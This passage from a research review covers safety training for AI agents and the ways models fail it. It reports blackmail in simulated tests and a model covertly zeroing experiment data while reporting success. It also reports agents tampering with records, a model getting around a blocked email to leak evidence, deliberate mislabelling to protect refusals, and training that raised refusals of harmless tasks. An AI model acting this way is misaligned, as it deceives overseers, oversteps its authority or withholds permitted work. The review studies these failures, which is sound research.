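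The content of the answers mattered more than the dilemmas. As a final step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the harmful rate was 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%, even though the dilemmas came from the same process.

CoinRun suggests a reason. When an agent runs right and collects the coin, its behaviour doesn't show which of the two it learned to pursue. Similarly, if an assistant finishes its work and leaves the blackmail material alone, it may respect people's privacy, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. Including the assistant's reasons in the transcript narrows down the explanations, much as moving the coin does. On this reading, safety training did lack data, specifically data that separates the intended values from other explanations of good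 behaviour. More agent transcripts alone wouldn't have supplied it.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) offers some support from outside Anthropic. In its experiments, a model instructed to act badly generated agent transcripts, and the harmful actions were filtered out. Models trained on the remainder still became misaligned, so what a model learns from a dataset can differ from the actions the dataset shows.

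Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had learned about AIs before any chat training. They trained a base model, which has had only pretraining, on synthetic documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. These results are consistent with bad expectations from pretraining driving the behaviour, but good examples might help whatever the cause.

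In the last experiment, the researchers added tools to chat-based safety training. The user's harmful request stayed the same and the tools were never useful for it, yet scores on the blackmail-style tests improved faster. The researchers call the reduction substantial in the paper's introduction, while in the results section they call the effect small but significant. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, so the tools may account for only part of the improvement. Still, the result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that tool descriptions alone weaken a model's refusal signal.

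### Training directly on agent tasks

A more obvious remedy is to train agents to refuse harmful tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this in *AgentAlign*. They listed 42 general abilities, such as searching the web or managing files, and used a language model to combine them into 240 sequences typical of harmful activity. They then turned each sequence into concrete harmful and harmless requests for an agent with simulated tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals to the harmful requests, and another model carried out the harmless ones. The final set had 18,749 examples, including some from existing tool-use datasets.

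The table shows three small open models before and after training, on the 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks of a benchmark called AgentHarm.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% and 79.5% | 0% and 2.8% | 69.1% and 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% and 85.8% | 0% and 5.7% | 53.4% and 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% and 88.6% | 0.6% and 12.5% | 45.9% and 53.5% |

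Training made the models refuse far more harmful tasks and moderately more harmless ones. They refused still more harmless tasks when Zhang and colleagues also prompted them to refuse harmful requests. Qwen then refused 97.2% of harmful tasks but also 29.0% of harmless ones, and the other two models refused 18.2% and 23.9% of harmless tasks.

Li and Zhao argue that safety training of this kind makes agents fail at multi-step work before any threat appears. Two of the three models here got better at harmless tasks, but this only partly answers their argument, because the training also included thousands of examples of competent tool use, which could hide a loss. When the researchers removed the newly generated harmless examples, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%.

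Direct training worked so well here, when 30 million tokens of good actions did so little for Claude, because the two studies address different failures. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, while in the blackmail tests the assigned work is harmless and the model comes up with the harm itself. AgentHarm's tasks are also similar in kind to the training tasks, so the gains don't show how the models would behave in very different situations.

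Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios, in situations far from them. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than versions trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

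Safety training in agent settings can at least last through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied legitimate but risky requests and found that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness.

### How far to trust the coverage explanation

Anthropic studied its own models, using tests it designed and training data that outsiders can't inspect. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

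Their argument against the other causes also has a weakness. Their main evidence is that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so it can hardly show whether training on coding or other abilities had caused the blackmail. A better test would be to train one base model several times, with and without agentic safety data and with and without the usual training for abilities, and compare the results.

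Some independent work is consistent with Anthropic's account. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that access to tools can by itself cause riskier behaviour in models that comply with safety rules in text.

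A model could also get a lower blackmail rate on the original test just by becoming better at recognizing tests. When Claude Opus 4 had to state whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation real and 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is well below the 2025 rates, so most of the improvement seems real, at least in this scenario.

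### New failures in 2026

The same report describes new failures that researchers found by searching for them in simulated deployments, where an AI played the other characters. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the experiment had run successfully. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Of the other 11 models, only one intervened covertly, in a single run, but most sometimes stopped or changed the experiment and told the team. In another scenario, a company founder asked an agent to tidy records that revealed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

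Lynch and colleagues separate these cases by whether the model noticed the harm. The agents that helped with the fraud generally didn't seem to recognise the harm, which is closer to a lapse in ability. Gemini noticed a conflict with its instructions and acted against them.

Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with the methods of *Teaching Claude Why*, also failed in a new way. In a simulated company that was misreporting a safety result, it first raised the matter internally. Leadership told it to drop the issue, and the system blocked its email to outsiders. It then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with safety researchers at other labs.

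The researchers refined these scenarios against particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank developers. The rates do show that fixing blackmail left other failures in place.

Failures have also occurred outside such simulations. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

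Not every such incident is evidence about aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that believed this may have been doing what it thought was its job.

### Telling a coverage gap from a wrong aim

Missing coverage and wrong aims can both explain the same failure, as in CoinRun, where missing coverage produced the wrong aim. A language model that fails in an unfamiliar setting may be improvising, or it may be pursuing a stable aim that it would also pursue elsewhere. More and better data should fix improvisation. If the aim is stable, training on known failures might only teach the model not to act on it in those cases.

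Several kinds of evidence would help to decide:

- Change the surface and keep the stakes. If the model's behaviour changes with its name or the layout of the tool descriptions, it is probably improvising. The experiments on Claude's name and on JSON point this way.
- Keep the surface and change the stakes. If the behaviour follows the consequences, the model is acting for the sake of some outcome.
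- Block one route. A model with a stable aim should look for another, in many different scenarios and without hints.
- Remove the failure in one setting and test in distant ones. A repair that holds only near the training data leaves open the possibility that the aim has survived.

The blackmail tests give mixed evidence on whether models have wrong aims. Models misbehaved only when something was at stake, which suggests they acted with a purpose. But Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, including opposed ones, so the prompt supplied much of that purpose. It also resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs where it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared its priorities, which is harder to attribute to the prompt.

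Lynch and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on changing stakes. Models labelled transcripts in which Claude refused an operator's instruction, such as to help maintain a surveillance system, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt stated that the "compliant" label would have that effect, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effects.

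This looks like an aim, and not one from science fiction. Safety training presumably encourages models to refuse to help with surveillance, and the judges extended this to protecting such refusals in other models, even by giving a false label. If so, the failure is a misgeneralised result of safety training rather than a fallback to pretraining. The aim was not very rigid, though. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels dropped to 6.7%, and in most of the other cases it gave no valid label, often because it openly declined the task.

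### Does reliability only track capability?

Another argument is that much of the work on reliability isn't specifically about safety, because ordinary progress will improve any score that rises with general capability. On this view, safety research should concentrate on problems that ordinary progress won't fix, and a developer who reports a gain on that kind of score as a safety advance is presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

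Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested which benchmarks this applies to. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on the dimension along which the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning varied most. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for resisting sycophancy, so more capable models tended to repeat a user's preferred answer more often.

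The models are long out of date, and a correlation doesn't show that progress will reduce a problem to an acceptable level, or do so soon. Ren and colleagues also didn't conclude that capable models are safe, since they found that knowledge useful for weapons grows with capability. But the argument is a good test for the language model failures that people now call distribution shift.

Greater capability only partly helps with stale facts. It can't supply the result of an election held after the training data ended. Newer models do better on recent events mostly because their data is newer. Since newer models also tend to be more capable, capability would correlate with accuracy on recent events even if it had no effect. Capability does matter once a search tool supplies the facts. In tests by Hu and colleagues, search helped the strongest models far more than the weakest.

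The argument fits rare facts best, if capability means model size. Li found a steady gain with each tenfold increase in parameters, but none from newer training methods at the same size. So increasing model size will keep helping, though slowly, while better reasoning may not. Average scores could also rise while people who ask about poorly documented places still get bad answers.

For prompt format, the answer depends on how robustness is measured. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between capability and accuracy on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks altered with typos, paraphrases and other changes. The correlation was 0.62 on the unaltered tasks. Accuracy on altered text therefore mostly reflects accuracy on ordinary text, as it did for image classifiers on ImageNet-C. The drop in accuracy caused by the alterations is a better measure of robustness, and GPT-5.4 still lost about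 nine points to mild typing errors. A prompt layout that weakens refusals is a different problem, because a model can understand a harmful request perfectly and still carry it out.

Abstention fits worst. Two common measures of calibration show why. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. For a model that gives each answer a confidence c and is right with probability P(c) at that confidence, it splits into two parts:

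Brier score = E[(P(c) − c)²] + E[P(c)(1 − P(c))]

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first term is zero for both, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, which makes the more accurate model look five times better calibrated. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with the square root of the first term.

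That agrees with the finding that larger models know more but aren't reliably better at abstaining. It also matters for the concern about silent failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because even a system that is accurate on average fails silently when its confidence is wrong.

Greater capability can make things worse when the problem may lie in a model's aims. In the 2025 tests, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 blackmailed in 10% of runs and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 in 96%. The pattern had exceptions, and later training lowered the rate in still more capable models. Ren and colleagues distrust intuitive arguments, including the distinction between ordinary and goal misgeneralisation. They are right that tests of human preference, which are often treated as measures of alignment, mostly track capability. But results on their own benchmarks of what models tend to do, rather than what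 they know, were related to capability quite differently.
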